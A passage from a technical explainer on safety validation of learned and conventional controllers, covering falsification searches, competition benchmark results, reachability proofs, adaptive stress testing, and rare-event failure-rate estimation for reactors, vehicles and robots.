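| Constant offset | 0.45 throughout | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Early spike | 0.62, then 0.10 throughout | −0.12 | 0.30 |

The run with the spike is the only one that breaks the hard limit, yet it has the best steady-state score. Similarly, one learned controller for automatic parking in the benchmark recovered well from fluctuations but broke its hard safety limit. Liveness requirements check that a controller does its work, because a robot that never moves passes every safety requirement. All the controllers in the benchmark passed their liveness requirements.

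Song and colleagues suspect that uneven results come partly from the training reward, in which some requirements can overshadow others. It therefore makes sense to search for violations of each requirement separately, even when a controller's total reward is high.

### The search loop

A disturbance that varies over time can take infinitely many shapes, so the engineers first describe it with a fixed list of numbers. They might split the reactor's 30 time units into six equal intervals and hold the feed temperature and feed concentration constant within each one. Every scenario is then a list of twelve numbers whose ranges come from the operating envelope.

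The program picks a first list, often at random, and the simulator runs the scenario. A monitor calculates the robustness score from the trace. An optimiser, an algorithm that looks for the lowest value of a function, then uses the scores so far to propose another list. The loop repeats until a score is negative or the program reaches its simulation limit. The same loop can test a robot arm, with the positions of objects in place of the feed. The following example search uses invented figures and only three numbers per scenario.

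| Simulation | Feed temperature | Feed concentration | Time of the change | Peak error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 K | +0.2 kmol/m³ | 8 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2 | +7 K | +0.3 kmol/m³ | 12 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | +8 K | +0.1 kmol/m³ | 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | +8 K | +0.7 kmol/m³ | 18 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 5 | +9 K | +0.9 kmol/m³ | 21 | 0.56 | −0.06 |

The first four runs all pass, and a pass-or-fail test would not distinguish between them. Their scores show that the fourth came closest to failing, so the optimiser next tries a similar but slightly more extreme scenario.

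The choice of numbers limits what the search can find. Intervals of five time units, for example, cannot express a feed that fluctuates every second. The format also affects how easily the search finds a failure it can reach. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for two input formats from a yearly competition that compares falsification tools on shared models. In one test, both formats were used with the same model of a car's automatic transmission and the same requirement, that the car stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When the format left the shape of the inputs largely open, random sampling broke the requirement in one attempt out of ten, after 923 simulations. When throttle and brake could change only in steps, at most every five time units, all ten attempts broke it, after about 20 simulations on average.

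### How the optimisers differ

The usual optimisers use only each run's input numbers and resulting score. They don't need access to the controller's internals, so they work equally well for a neural network and a PID loop. They differ in what information they keep from past runs and in how readily they leave a promising area to search elsewhere.

Nelder-Mead keeps a small set of scenarios, one more than the number of values that describe each scenario, so thirteen for the reactor, which has twelve. At each step it takes the scenario with the highest score, which is the furthest from failing, and reflects it through the middle of the others. If the new scenario scores lower, the method may go further in that direction, and if not, it shrinks the set. This works well when the score changes smoothly, but the search can settle at a local minimum that isn't below zero, and so isn't a failure.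 Global versions restart from several places to make this less likely.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of scenarios from a bell-shaped distribution. It then shifts the centre of the distribution towards the scenarios with the lowest scores and reshapes the spread to match them. If the lowest-scoring scenarios all have a warm, rich feed, later batches will tend to raise the feed's temperature and richness together. The method needs several batches to detect such a pattern, which is a drawback when each simulation is slow.

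Simulated annealing keeps a single scenario and changes it slightly at random. It always accepts a change that lowers the score. It also accepts a change that raises the score by Δ, with probability

P = e^(−Δ/T)

The "temperature" T is a search setting, unrelated to the reactor, that starts high and falls during the search. With T = 0.1, the method accepts a rise of 0.05 about 61% of the time, which lets it climb out of a shallow dip. Once T has fallen to 0.01, it accepts the same rise less than 1% of the time.

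Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores from completed simulations. For any untried scenario, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for that prediction. The method then runs the scenario that looks most promising, either because its predicted score is low or because the prediction is very uncertain. This extra calculation is worthwhile when one simulation takes minutes or hours. However, the model usually assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores, and Elimelech and colleagues point out that performance can drop significantly when a complicated requirement breaks that assumption. A tripping interlock could have the same effect, because a tiny change in the feed then determines whether the run continues.

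### The 2022 benchmark

The benchmark from Song and colleagues has nine systems, each with a conventional controller and one to four learned ones. In each system, at least one controller met its hard safety requirement in all 100 random runs, and the researchers concluded that random runs were too weak a test. Their four search methods were global Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES from the Breach toolbox, and simulated annealing and SOAR from the S-TaLiRo toolbox. SOAR is related to Bayesian optimisation and restarts when it stops making progress.

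The table shows how many of 30 attempts found a violation. Each attempt ran up to 300 simulations. The researchers trained the controllers with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO, A2C and DDPG.

| Controller | Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, conventional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Reactor, each of three learned controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
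| Engine fuel, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Engine fuel, learned with PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Engine fuel, learned with A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Engine fuel, learned with DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At least one search method found a violation by eight of the benchmark's nine conventional controllers but by only 11 of its 23 learned ones. Song and colleagues blamed the search methods, but the other 12 learned controllers may have been better. On the study's companion web page, *RQ2*, the researchers accept both explanations. They write that the reactor result proves the quality of the learned controllers "to a certain extent", and that a learned controller's behaviour can create more local dips and sharp corners in the score, which makes the search harder.

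The fuel controllers provide the best evidence that a weak search can miss a failure. Nelder-Mead found a failure in the PPO controller in every attempt, after about seven simulations on average, while simulated annealing and SOAR found none in all 60 of their attempts. An engineer using only the S-TaLiRo toolbox would have found no failures in a controller that had an easily reachable one. Nelder-Mead's short searches suggest that the failure lies at some extreme combination of inputs, which it tried early and the other two methods never reached. The ranking was reversed on the conventional fuel controller, so always choosing Nelder-Mead would not have solved the problem.

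The reactor results fit the other explanation better. All four methods broke the conventional controller in the same simulator, so the input format allowed damaging scenarios. One of the three learned controllers also had a good maximum error in the random runs, where the conventional controller did badly. But another reactor result is a reason for caution. The researchers built a mixed controller that averaged the commands of the conventional controller and a learned one. Of 120 attempts to falsify it, 119 found no violation, but one, by SOAR, found a violation after 189 simulations. The paper's text lists this controller among those that no search falsified, but its table records the violation.

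The three learned reactor controllers are therefore probably better than the conventional one at keeping the error within 0.5, at least under the simulated disturbances.

### Replacing the network with a simpler program

A search that uses hundreds of simulations also has to run the neural network at every step of each one. In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) cite networks that take 4 to 50 times as long to compute a command as a linear controller, which only multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

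The tool Synthify first generates a short program that imitates the neural network controller using one or a few linear controllers. For a reactor, the program might use one set of weights below 340 K and another above it. Synthify then searches for failing scenarios using this program instead of the network. The imitation is rough, but it may be good enough to indicate which scenarios are dangerous. Engineers should rerun every failing scenario with the real network, because a failure of the program alone is not evidence against the controller.

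Synthify also handles requirements made of several parts joined by "and". An ordinary search tends to keep reporting violations of the part that breaks most easily. Synthify chooses one part at a time using an ε-greedy rule. With a small probability ε it picks a part at random, and otherwise it picks the part that currently looks most promising. It then applies simulated annealing to that part alone.

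Shi and colleagues tested Synthify on eight public control systems against PSY-TaLiRo, a falsification tool that won a prize at ARCH-COMP in 2022. With the same number of attempts, Synthify's success rate was 83.5% higher on average, and it completed those attempts 5.6 times as fast. It needed about a thirteenth of the time to find a single violation, and the violations it found covered 137.7% more of the requirements' separate parts.

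Replacing the network with a faster stand-in saves only the computing time that the network uses. If a detailed reactor model takes 90% of the time and the network 10%, the stand-in shortens the run by at most a tenth. The search can also miss failures when it uses a stand-in. For example, the network may give a strange command in a narrow band of temperatures, and a stand-in made of a few linear rules would probably smooth that band away. A second search with the original network, starting from the lowest-scoring scenarios of the first, would recover some of these failures.

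### Falsification tools in 2026

Eight tools took part in the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP. Each had ten attempts per requirement, generally with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. In their July report, Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner because no tool was clearly better than the others and several did not cover all the models. They note that some tools need time-consuming tuning for every experiment.

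Newer tools change the standard loop in different ways. ARIsTEO, which is for simulators that take hours per run, fits a fast approximation to the whole model, searches it, and checks any failure on the original. ForeSee handles mismatched units by breaking a requirement into parts and deciding which part's score to follow. CRLFal, new this year, trains a neural network to observe the system's state during a run and choose the next piece of the disturbance, with a reward at each step for bringing the system closer to a violation. Adaptive stress testing also builds disturbances step by step, but it looks for the most probable ones that lead to failure.

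GLLMPro, the other new method, uses a language model instead of an optimiser. The model, a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, receives the requirement, a description of the inputs and the scores of earlier scenarios, then proposes up to eight new scenarios at a time. Ordinary software discards any that are invalid or already run. The language model in the York study also wrote scenarios, but its instructions were based on success and collision counts rather than a robustness score.

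The next table compares four methods on requirements with a fixed input format. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those attempts. ConBO-LS is a form of Bayesian optimisation from Ψ-TaLiRo (formerly spelled PSY-TaLiRo). It is at a disadvantage because it had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements of a model.

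| Requirement | Random sampling | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below speed 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after a shift | 10 (48) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) | 10 (37) |
| Magnet returns to its target, tight tolerance | 10 (277) | 10 (127) | 10 (158) | 10 (76) |
| Magnet returns to its target, looser tolerance | 4 (358) | 5 (809) | 10 (170) | 0 |

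The language model's first scenario violated the speed requirement in all ten attempts. The prompts kept the original signal names, and "throttle" and "brake" make full throttle an obvious input to try against a speed limit. These public benchmarks may also have been in the model's training data. A company's own plant model would usually have descriptive signal names too, but it would not have been in the training data. For the gear requirement, where the names are less helpful in choosing an input, GLLMPro needed over three times as many simulations as random sampling.

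The magnet system is the most relevant here because its controller is a neural network. The network has to hold a magnet in the air at a position that changes during the run. If the magnet strays too far from that position, it has to return within two seconds and stay close for another second. With the tight tolerance, all four methods found a violation in every attempt. With the looser tolerance, some methods found a violation in all ten attempts and others in none, although the controller was the same. This supports the point about weak searches more directly than the 2022 benchmark does, because the tools are current and were allowed five times as many simulations.

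Random sampling found a failing scenario in all ten attempts for roughly half of the requirements with fixed input formats. Engineers should therefore try it first. It takes almost no effort to set up, and a more sophisticated tool is worth tuning only if it performs better on the plant in question.

No tool that reported results found a failure in the competition's other neural controller, which regulates the pressure in a steam condenser. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. The benchmark lets the steam flow vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, a quarter of a percent either side of its normal value, so the result doesn't show how the controller would handle a larger change.

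The organisers also check the reported failures by replaying the inputs in independent software. For one engine requirement, this check rejected some of ARIsTEO's scenarios because the throttle was at exactly 61.2 degrees, just outside the permitted range. The original values were slightly below 61.2, but exporting them had rounded them up. Failures often occur at the edge of an input's permitted range, so engineers should store failing scenarios at full precision and replay them before changing the controller.

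### When a search finds nothing

Repeating a search shows how reliably it finds violations. If each attempt had a 10% chance of finding one, the probability that 30 attempts would all find nothing would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty empty attempts are therefore good evidence that the chance per attempt is below roughly 10%. Ten empty attempts only rule out chances above about 26%. These figures describe the search method rather than the plant, because a method that never tries the dangerous conditions has a success rate of zero even if the plant often runs under them.

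The lowest score the search reached is more informative than the number of attempts that found no failure. If the lowest score for the reactor is 0.31, the search never pushed the error above 0.19, and the controller had a comfortable margin in every scenario the search tried. If the lowest score is 0.01, a slightly warmer feed or a small error in the simulator could be enough for a violation. If the scores were still falling when the allowance ran out, that is a reason to continue the search.

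Engineers can also test the search itself by planting a fault in the controller. For example, they could make the controller ignore the thermometer whenever the feed is above 305 K and richer than 10.8 kmol/m³, then run the same search. If the search misses the planted fault, they have little reason to trust it on the unmodified controller. The fault should be about as rare as the failures they worry about, because almost any search will find one that is triggered often.

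Running methods of different types is useful for the same reason. On the fuel controllers, Nelder-Mead and SOAR together would have found every violation that any of the four methods found. It also helps to start the search with scenarios that made an earlier controller in the same plant fail, although the new controller may handle them.

Some tools estimate what share of the input space leads to a violation. Part-X, another method in Ψ-TaLiRo, does this by dividing the space into regions and fitting a statistical model in each. For one requirement about a chain of five cars, it found no violations and gave an upper limit of zero for that share at 95% confidence. CRLFal found a violation of the same requirement in eight of ten attempts, after about 44 simulations on average. For another requirement on the same cars, Part-X found violations in all ten attempts but still gave an upper limit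 of zero. The failing regions may be so small that the estimate misses them, but an estimate of zero does not prove that a controller is safe. Khandait and colleagues report these figures but do not analyse them in depth.

### What reachability proofs can cover

Reachability analysis avoids missing scenarios by tracking whole sets of states, starting with a box that contains every permitted starting state. At each step, the tool calculates a range that contains every command the network could give for the current set, then uses that range to calculate a region that contains every state the plant could reach before the next command.

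The regions have to be larger than the true sets of states, because the exact sets are too complicated to compute, and the excess can build up. For example, a controller might halve a deviation x at every step, so that the new value is x − 0.5x. If x lies between 1 and 2, the true result lies between 0.5 and 1. A simple calculation treats the two terms as unrelated, so it subtracts a number between 0.5 and 1 from a number between 1 and 2 and gets a range from 0 to 1.5. This range is 1.5 times as wide as the original, when it should be half as wide. After ten such steps, the calculated range is 58 times its original width, and the tool can no longer exclude anything. Modern tools keep track of how the terms depend on each other, which slows this growth but doesn't always stop it.

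ARCH-COMP has a separate category for such proofs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and twelve benchmarks, all with neural controllers. The largest plants have twelve state variables. The table shows some results from CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers of the network | Simulated time | Result |
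|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | proved in 3 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | proved in 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | proved in 412 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | proved in 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | undecided after 95 s |

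Proofs of this kind now cover plants with about a dozen variables and networks with a few hundred neurons, over seconds of simulated time. The starting boxes are also small. The drone's position and speed could each vary by 0.4 in either direction, but its angles and rotation rates all had to start at exactly zero. For a pole balancing on a cart, CORA succeeded only after the researchers shrank the box to 40% of its original size in each of four dimensions, leaving under 3% of its volume.

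The number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. CORA handled the twelve-variable drone but not the four-variable spacecraft, whose simulated runs looked stable while the calculated region kept growing over the 40 seconds. The robot had two networks of the same size for the same task, and CORA needed about 180 times as long for the one with standard training on single points as for the one trained on whole sets of states. A company that wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training the controller.

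None of the twelve benchmarks is a chemical process. The stirred-tank reactor has only two state variables, so its size would not rule out a proof, but the tool would have to cover every way the feed disturbances could vary throughout the run. It would also need the plant's equations, while falsification needs only a runnable simulator. Elimelech and colleagues add that the general reachability problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, and that these methods do not naturally handle requirements about the order and timing of events. A language-model supervisor's network is far too large for these methods.

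The two approaches work well together in practice. CORA first runs random simulations and attempts a proof only if none of them breaks the requirement. For a learned reactor controller, engineers could try to prove that the temperature stays bounded in a small region around the final operating point, where runaway is most likely to begin. They could use falsification for start-up, large feed changes and sensor faults.

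## How often would the failures occur?

Suppose a search finds that the reactor's controller breaks its requirement when the feed is 9 K too warm and 0.9 kmol/m³ too concentrated. The company may accept the risk if those conditions coincide once in a thousand years, but the controller isn't fit to run the plant if they coincide every Monday, when a storage tank that stood in the sun all weekend comes into use. The failing scenario is the same in both cases, so engineers also need to know how probable it is.

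*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that in many fields a search can almost always find some failure. Its example is an oncoming car that swerves into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the safe deployment of autonomous software agents depends on how often catastrophic events might occur, rather than whether they can.

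*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any failure, most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable one, and failure probability estimation calculates the chance that a run with naturally occurring disturbances will fail. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that the last task can accomplish all three, because it produces a distribution of failures.

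### The most probable failure

Adaptive stress testing turns the search for the most probable failure into a sequential decision problem, the kind reinforcement learning solves when it trains a controller, except that the learner chooses disturbances instead of commands. At each time step, it observes the simulator's state s and picks a disturbance x as its action. The simulator computes how the controller and plant respond, and the learner receives a reward. Lee and colleagues define the reward in three cases.

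| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run continues | log p(x given s), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability in that state |
| The run ends in a failure | a fixed bonus |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d measures how far the run was from failing |

If the disturbances are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying them, so the most probable sequence earns the highest total reward among those that end in a failure. For a reactor, d could be the robustness score.

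A deliberately crude reactor model illustrates such a search. In each interval, the feed temperature deviates independently from its usual value, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 K. The tank's excess temperature keeps 80% of its value from one interval to the next and gains half of the feed's deviation. The run fails if the excess reaches 4 K. A feed deviation of x kelvin adds −x²/8 to the total log-likelihood, apart from a constant that is the same for every sequence.

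| Sequence | Feed deviation in each interval (K) | Tank excess after each interval (K) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 4.0 | −8.0 |
| Steady | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.7, 3.7, 4.4 | −4.5 |
| Rising | 1.8, 2.2, 2.8, 3.5 | 0.9, 1.8, 2.9, 4.0 | −3.5 |

All three sequences cause a failure. The steady one is about 33 times (e³·⁵) as probable as the jump, and the rising one is almost 90 times as probable. An engineer who tested only extreme feed temperatures would have tried the jump and missed the two mild sequences, which are more likely.

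The bonus has to be large. Without one, an undisturbed run in this example, which ends 4 K short of a failure, would score −4 and beat the steady sequence. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) instead give a failure a reward of zero and penalise a run that misses it. To test a neural network that balances a pole on a cart, they set the penalty at 10,000 plus a term for the distance from failure. The distance term matters because a learner rewarded for probable disturbances may learn to choose nothing else and never find a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*.

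Some simulators, especially those that contain a supplier's software, don't provide access to their state. Lee and colleagues handled this by letting the learner choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds produce the same run, so the learner can return to an earlier moment by replaying them. They tested a prototype of ACAS X, which gives pilots instructions to climb or descend when two aircraft come too close. In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search found a near collision in 18. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. The near collisions rarely had a single cause. In one, the aircraft turned towards each other and then crossed in altitude during the few seconds that a pilot takes to react.

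A variant of the method suits a factory that is replacing an older controller. It runs two simulators on the same seeds and rewards the learner when the new system fails and the old one doesn't. From 2,700 starting situations, Lee and colleagues found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39 on which TCAS failed but ACAS X did not.

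Engineers who often retrain a controller may prefer to keep the trained adversary, because a fixed sequence of disturbances may no longer cause a failure once the controller has changed. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to test self-driving cars, and these adversaries still found violations after the car's model changed. The researchers also used temporal logic to exclude unreasonable behaviour by the adversary, such as a leading car driving backwards.

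Koren and colleagues note that the most probable failure sets an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. This bound applies to each failing sequence, but not to their combined likelihood. A million other failing sequences, each half as probable, would together be 500,000 times as probable as the one the search returned. The likelihoods are also hard to interpret on their own. Lee and colleagues report 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near collision, but this is a probability density, which can be used to rank sequences but can't be converted directly into failures per year.

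### Counting failures in plain simulation

Engineers can estimate the failure rate directly from runs sampled at random from the plant's distribution of disturbances. They can't do this with scenarios from a falsification search, because the search is designed to favour dangerous conditions.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher at 95% confidence, engineers need this chance to be at most 5%:

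(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

By the rule of three, if n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 runs without a failure, which would take one computer three weeks at a minute per run. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then retrain the controller to remove the failure, they have to start counting again, since the earlier runs tested a different controller.

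Testers also have to convert the failure rate per run into an expected time between failures. If each run represents one batch and the plant makes 20 batches a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means a failure about every 16 months. That may be acceptable for an off-specification batch but not for a runaway reaction.

Measuring a rate takes far more runs than setting a limit on it. The estimate is the number of failures divided by n, and its relative standard error is

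√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(expected number of failures)

Estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, this means a million runs, or nearly two years at a minute each. With only 10,000 runs, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures and estimating the rate as zero. *Multilevel Splitting* warns that straightforward simulation can easily misjudge small probabilities by orders of magnitude.

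### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation, then corrects for having done so. Engineers draw the disturbances from a new distribution q instead of the plant's distribution p. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) gives the standard weight for each run:

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the total number of runs. Suppose 1% of batches have a very warm feed, the controller fails in 1% of those, and it never fails otherwise. The true rate is then 1 in 10,000. If engineers give half of 10,000 simulated runs a warm feed, they can expect about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is 50 × 0.02/10,000, which is again 1 in 10,000. Plain simulation would need 500,000 runs to produce as many failures.

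The method goes wrong when q neglects conditions that also cause failures. Suppose the engineers are sure that warm feeds are the problem and use them in 99.9% of the runs, but the controller also fails in 1 of every 1,000 batches with an ordinary feed. The true failure rate is then about 11 in 10,000. Only 10 of their 10,000 runs have an ordinary feed, so there is a 99% chance that none of those fails. The engineers would then report a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would look precise because it is based on about 100 failures. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single failure with a weight of 990 would raise the estimate to about 10%.

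The effective sample size can reveal the problem. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of runs when all the weights are the same, but in this example it is about 10 for 10,000 simulations.

If q gives zero probability to a condition that causes failures, more runs will not correct the estimate. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) therefore requires q to cover every failure that p allows. A simple safeguard is to draw some runs from p, the plant's own distribution. If 10% of the runs come from p, q is at least 0.1p everywhere and no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a mixture of this kind to keep the weights bounded.

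Long runs are also difficult because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every time step. After 100 steps, the weight is about 14,000 if each ratio is 1.1 and about 0.00003 if each is 0.9. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) cites earlier research that substantially reduced this variation by weighting the states a system visits instead of whole runs.

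Adaptive stress testing can help engineers choose q, since the most probable failure shows roughly where to concentrate the runs. According to *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, knowing that failure approximately may be enough, because random sampling around it also finds nearby failures. The cross-entropy method finds q automatically. It draws a batch of scenarios, selects the worst 1–20%, fits a new distribution to them using their weights, and repeats. For learned controllers, Corso and colleagues also describe using earlier versions from training. These fail more often but in related ways, so they can show where the finished controller is likely to fail.

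### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates how often a rare failure occurs by dividing the path to it into a series of less rare steps. Engineers set several thresholds for the robustness score, ending at zero, and estimate the chance that a run falls below each one given that it has already fallen below the one before. The failure rate is the product of these chances. The table shows four levels for the reactor, with invented thresholds.

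| Level | Robustness score below | Chance, given the previous level | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The program starts with 1,000 random scenarios, keeps the 100 with the lowest scores, and uses the highest of those scores as the first threshold. It copies those 100 scenarios until there are 1,000 again, then makes a small random change to each copy. It accepts changes in a way that is consistent with the probabilities of the disturbances and rejects any that raise the score above the threshold. It repeats these steps until the threshold reaches zero.

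In the ideal case, where the runs at each level are independent, each level adds (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error. Four levels add 0.036, which gives a relative error of about 19%. Splitting uses 4,000 runs to reach this accuracy, while plain simulation would need about 278,000.

The real reduction in runs is smaller because copies of the same scenario resemble each other, so they provide less information than independent runs. Making the copies more different takes several random changes, and each change requires another simulation. With ten changes per copy after each of the first three levels, the total rises to 31,000 runs, about a ninth of what plain simulation needs.

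Splitting also relies on the score falling gradually as scenarios get closer to a failure. If a controller performs well at most feed temperatures but gives a disastrous command in one narrow band, the scenarios near that band may score well and drop out at the first level, which would make the estimate too low.

### Failure rates of learned controllers

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to neural networks controlling a simulated four-legged robot on difficult terrain. A separate network scored the risk of each of 10,000 pieces of terrain. The researchers used the scores to collect more training data from risky terrain, but sampled some of it uniformly so that every piece could still appear. They trained a specialist network on the data, and the robot switched to it when the risk score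 was high. They estimated the failure rates with importance weights.

The original controller failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 runs. After six rounds of training the rate was 2.43, and lowering the threshold for switching to the specialist reduced it to 1.47 without further training. Measuring the failure rate takes more runs as the controller improves. Plain simulation would need about 280,000 runs to observe 100 failures of the original controller, and about 680,000 for the trained controller with the lower threshold.

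The same study includes tasks closer to factory work, in which a simulated robot arm inserts a peg or stacks a cube while random forces push it. Failures were common enough to count directly. With 25,000 runs per task, the average failure rate fell from 5.84% to 2.08%.

He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that picked up a banana and put it down elsewhere. The weighted failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72%, but the 50 trials had an effective sample size of 12.44. Even 12 ordinary trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 22%, so the 3.72% figure is very uncertain, as the researchers acknowledge.

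None of these experiments involved a manufacturing process, and Corso and colleagues name autonomous cars and aircraft as the two main applications. The calculations would be the same for a reactor, but a chemical plant has slower disturbances and longer runs, which make the products of weights harder to control.

A language-model supervisor also adds randomness. Yang and colleagues estimate how often such a model produces a given rare output by slightly altering its weights to make the output more common, then correcting for the change with importance sampling. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 rare events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. A supervisor that makes one decision a minute makes about 526,000 a year, so even a one-in-a-million error would occur roughly every two years.

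### When the assumed probabilities are wrong

All these methods take the disturbance distribution p as given, but engineers have to estimate it from records or expert judgement. The near-collision rates that Lee and colleagues quote for ACAS X and TCAS show how much the results depend on this estimate. The table gives the rates per 10,000 encounters in three sets of simulated encounters.

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | TCAS | ACAS X |
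|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

Each ACAS X figure corresponds to more than 1,000 near collisions, so the random error should be about 3% or less. Yet the highest rate is over 100 times the lowest. The comparison between the systems is more stable, since ACAS X did better in all three sets, by 17% to 54%. Simulation can therefore be more reliable for choosing between two controllers than for predicting how often either will fail.

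An error in the assumed fault rate causes a proportional error in the estimated failure rate. Suppose a plant's records show two stuck cooling valves in 20,000 batches, or 1 in 10,000, and the controller fails in 20% of simulated runs with a stuck valve. The estimated failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 1 in 50,000 batches. At 20 batches a day, that is about one failure every seven years. But with only two recorded faults, the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate runs from 0.12 to 3.6 per 10,000 batches, so the controller might fail as rarely as once in 57 years or more often than once in two years. Another million simulations would make the 20% figure more precise but leave this range almost unchanged.

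The tails of a distribution, its most extreme values, are even harder to estimate. If the feed temperature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 K, it is at least 8 K too warm in about 1 of every 32,000 intervals. Under a heavier-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation, Student's t with five degrees of freedom, this happens in about 1 of every 560. A plant with 500 past measurements might have no example under either distribution.

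The choice between these distributions also changes which failure appears most probable. In the crude reactor model, the steady sequence was 33 times as probable as the single jump, but with the heavier tail it was only about a third as probable. An adaptive stress test based on the wrong distribution could direct engineers to the wrong failure.

Faults with a common cause are another source of error. Suppose each of two thermometers reads badly wrong in 1 of every 1,000 batches, and the controller fails only when both do. If the faults are independent, the controller fails in 1 batch per million. If 5% of each thermometer's faults come from a cause shared by both thermometers, such as a power supply or a technician's calibration mistake, it fails in about 51 batches per million.

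Disturbances can also depend on each other over time. Under the normal distribution, the feed is at least 3 K too warm in about 7% of intervals. If the intervals were independent, the chance of four such intervals in a row would be about 1 in 50,000. If the feed in all four comes from the same warm storage tank, the chance is about 1 in 15. Lee and colleagues assume independence over time, so engineers who apply their formulation to a plant should include the slowly changing cause, such as the tank's temperature, in the simulator's state.

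Engineers should therefore report the fault rate separately from the chance of failure given the fault, and repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible fault rates. With importance sampling, they can do this without running any more simulations by recalculating the weights for each new p, provided the existing runs cover the conditions that have become more probable. If the failure rate is unacceptable at the highest plausible fault rate, the plant needs better fault records or a controller that can tolerate the fault.

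## How are robots and the people near them tested?

A worker who steps into a robot's path is also a disturbance, but engineers can rarely estimate how often this will happen because most near misses go unrecorded. They can still search for the mistakes that would end in an injury by putting a simulated worker into the computer model of the robot cell and letting a search algorithm choose the worker's actions.

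Simulating only a worker who follows the procedure would miss most hazards. In a well-planned cell, the normal workflow keeps people away from the moving robot, so simulating a worker who makes no mistakes won't show that a safety mat is narrow enough to walk around. Safety standards therefore require companies to consider workers' errors before a cell goes into use. Teams rely mostly on checklists and experience to do this.

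### Stopping distance, speed and force

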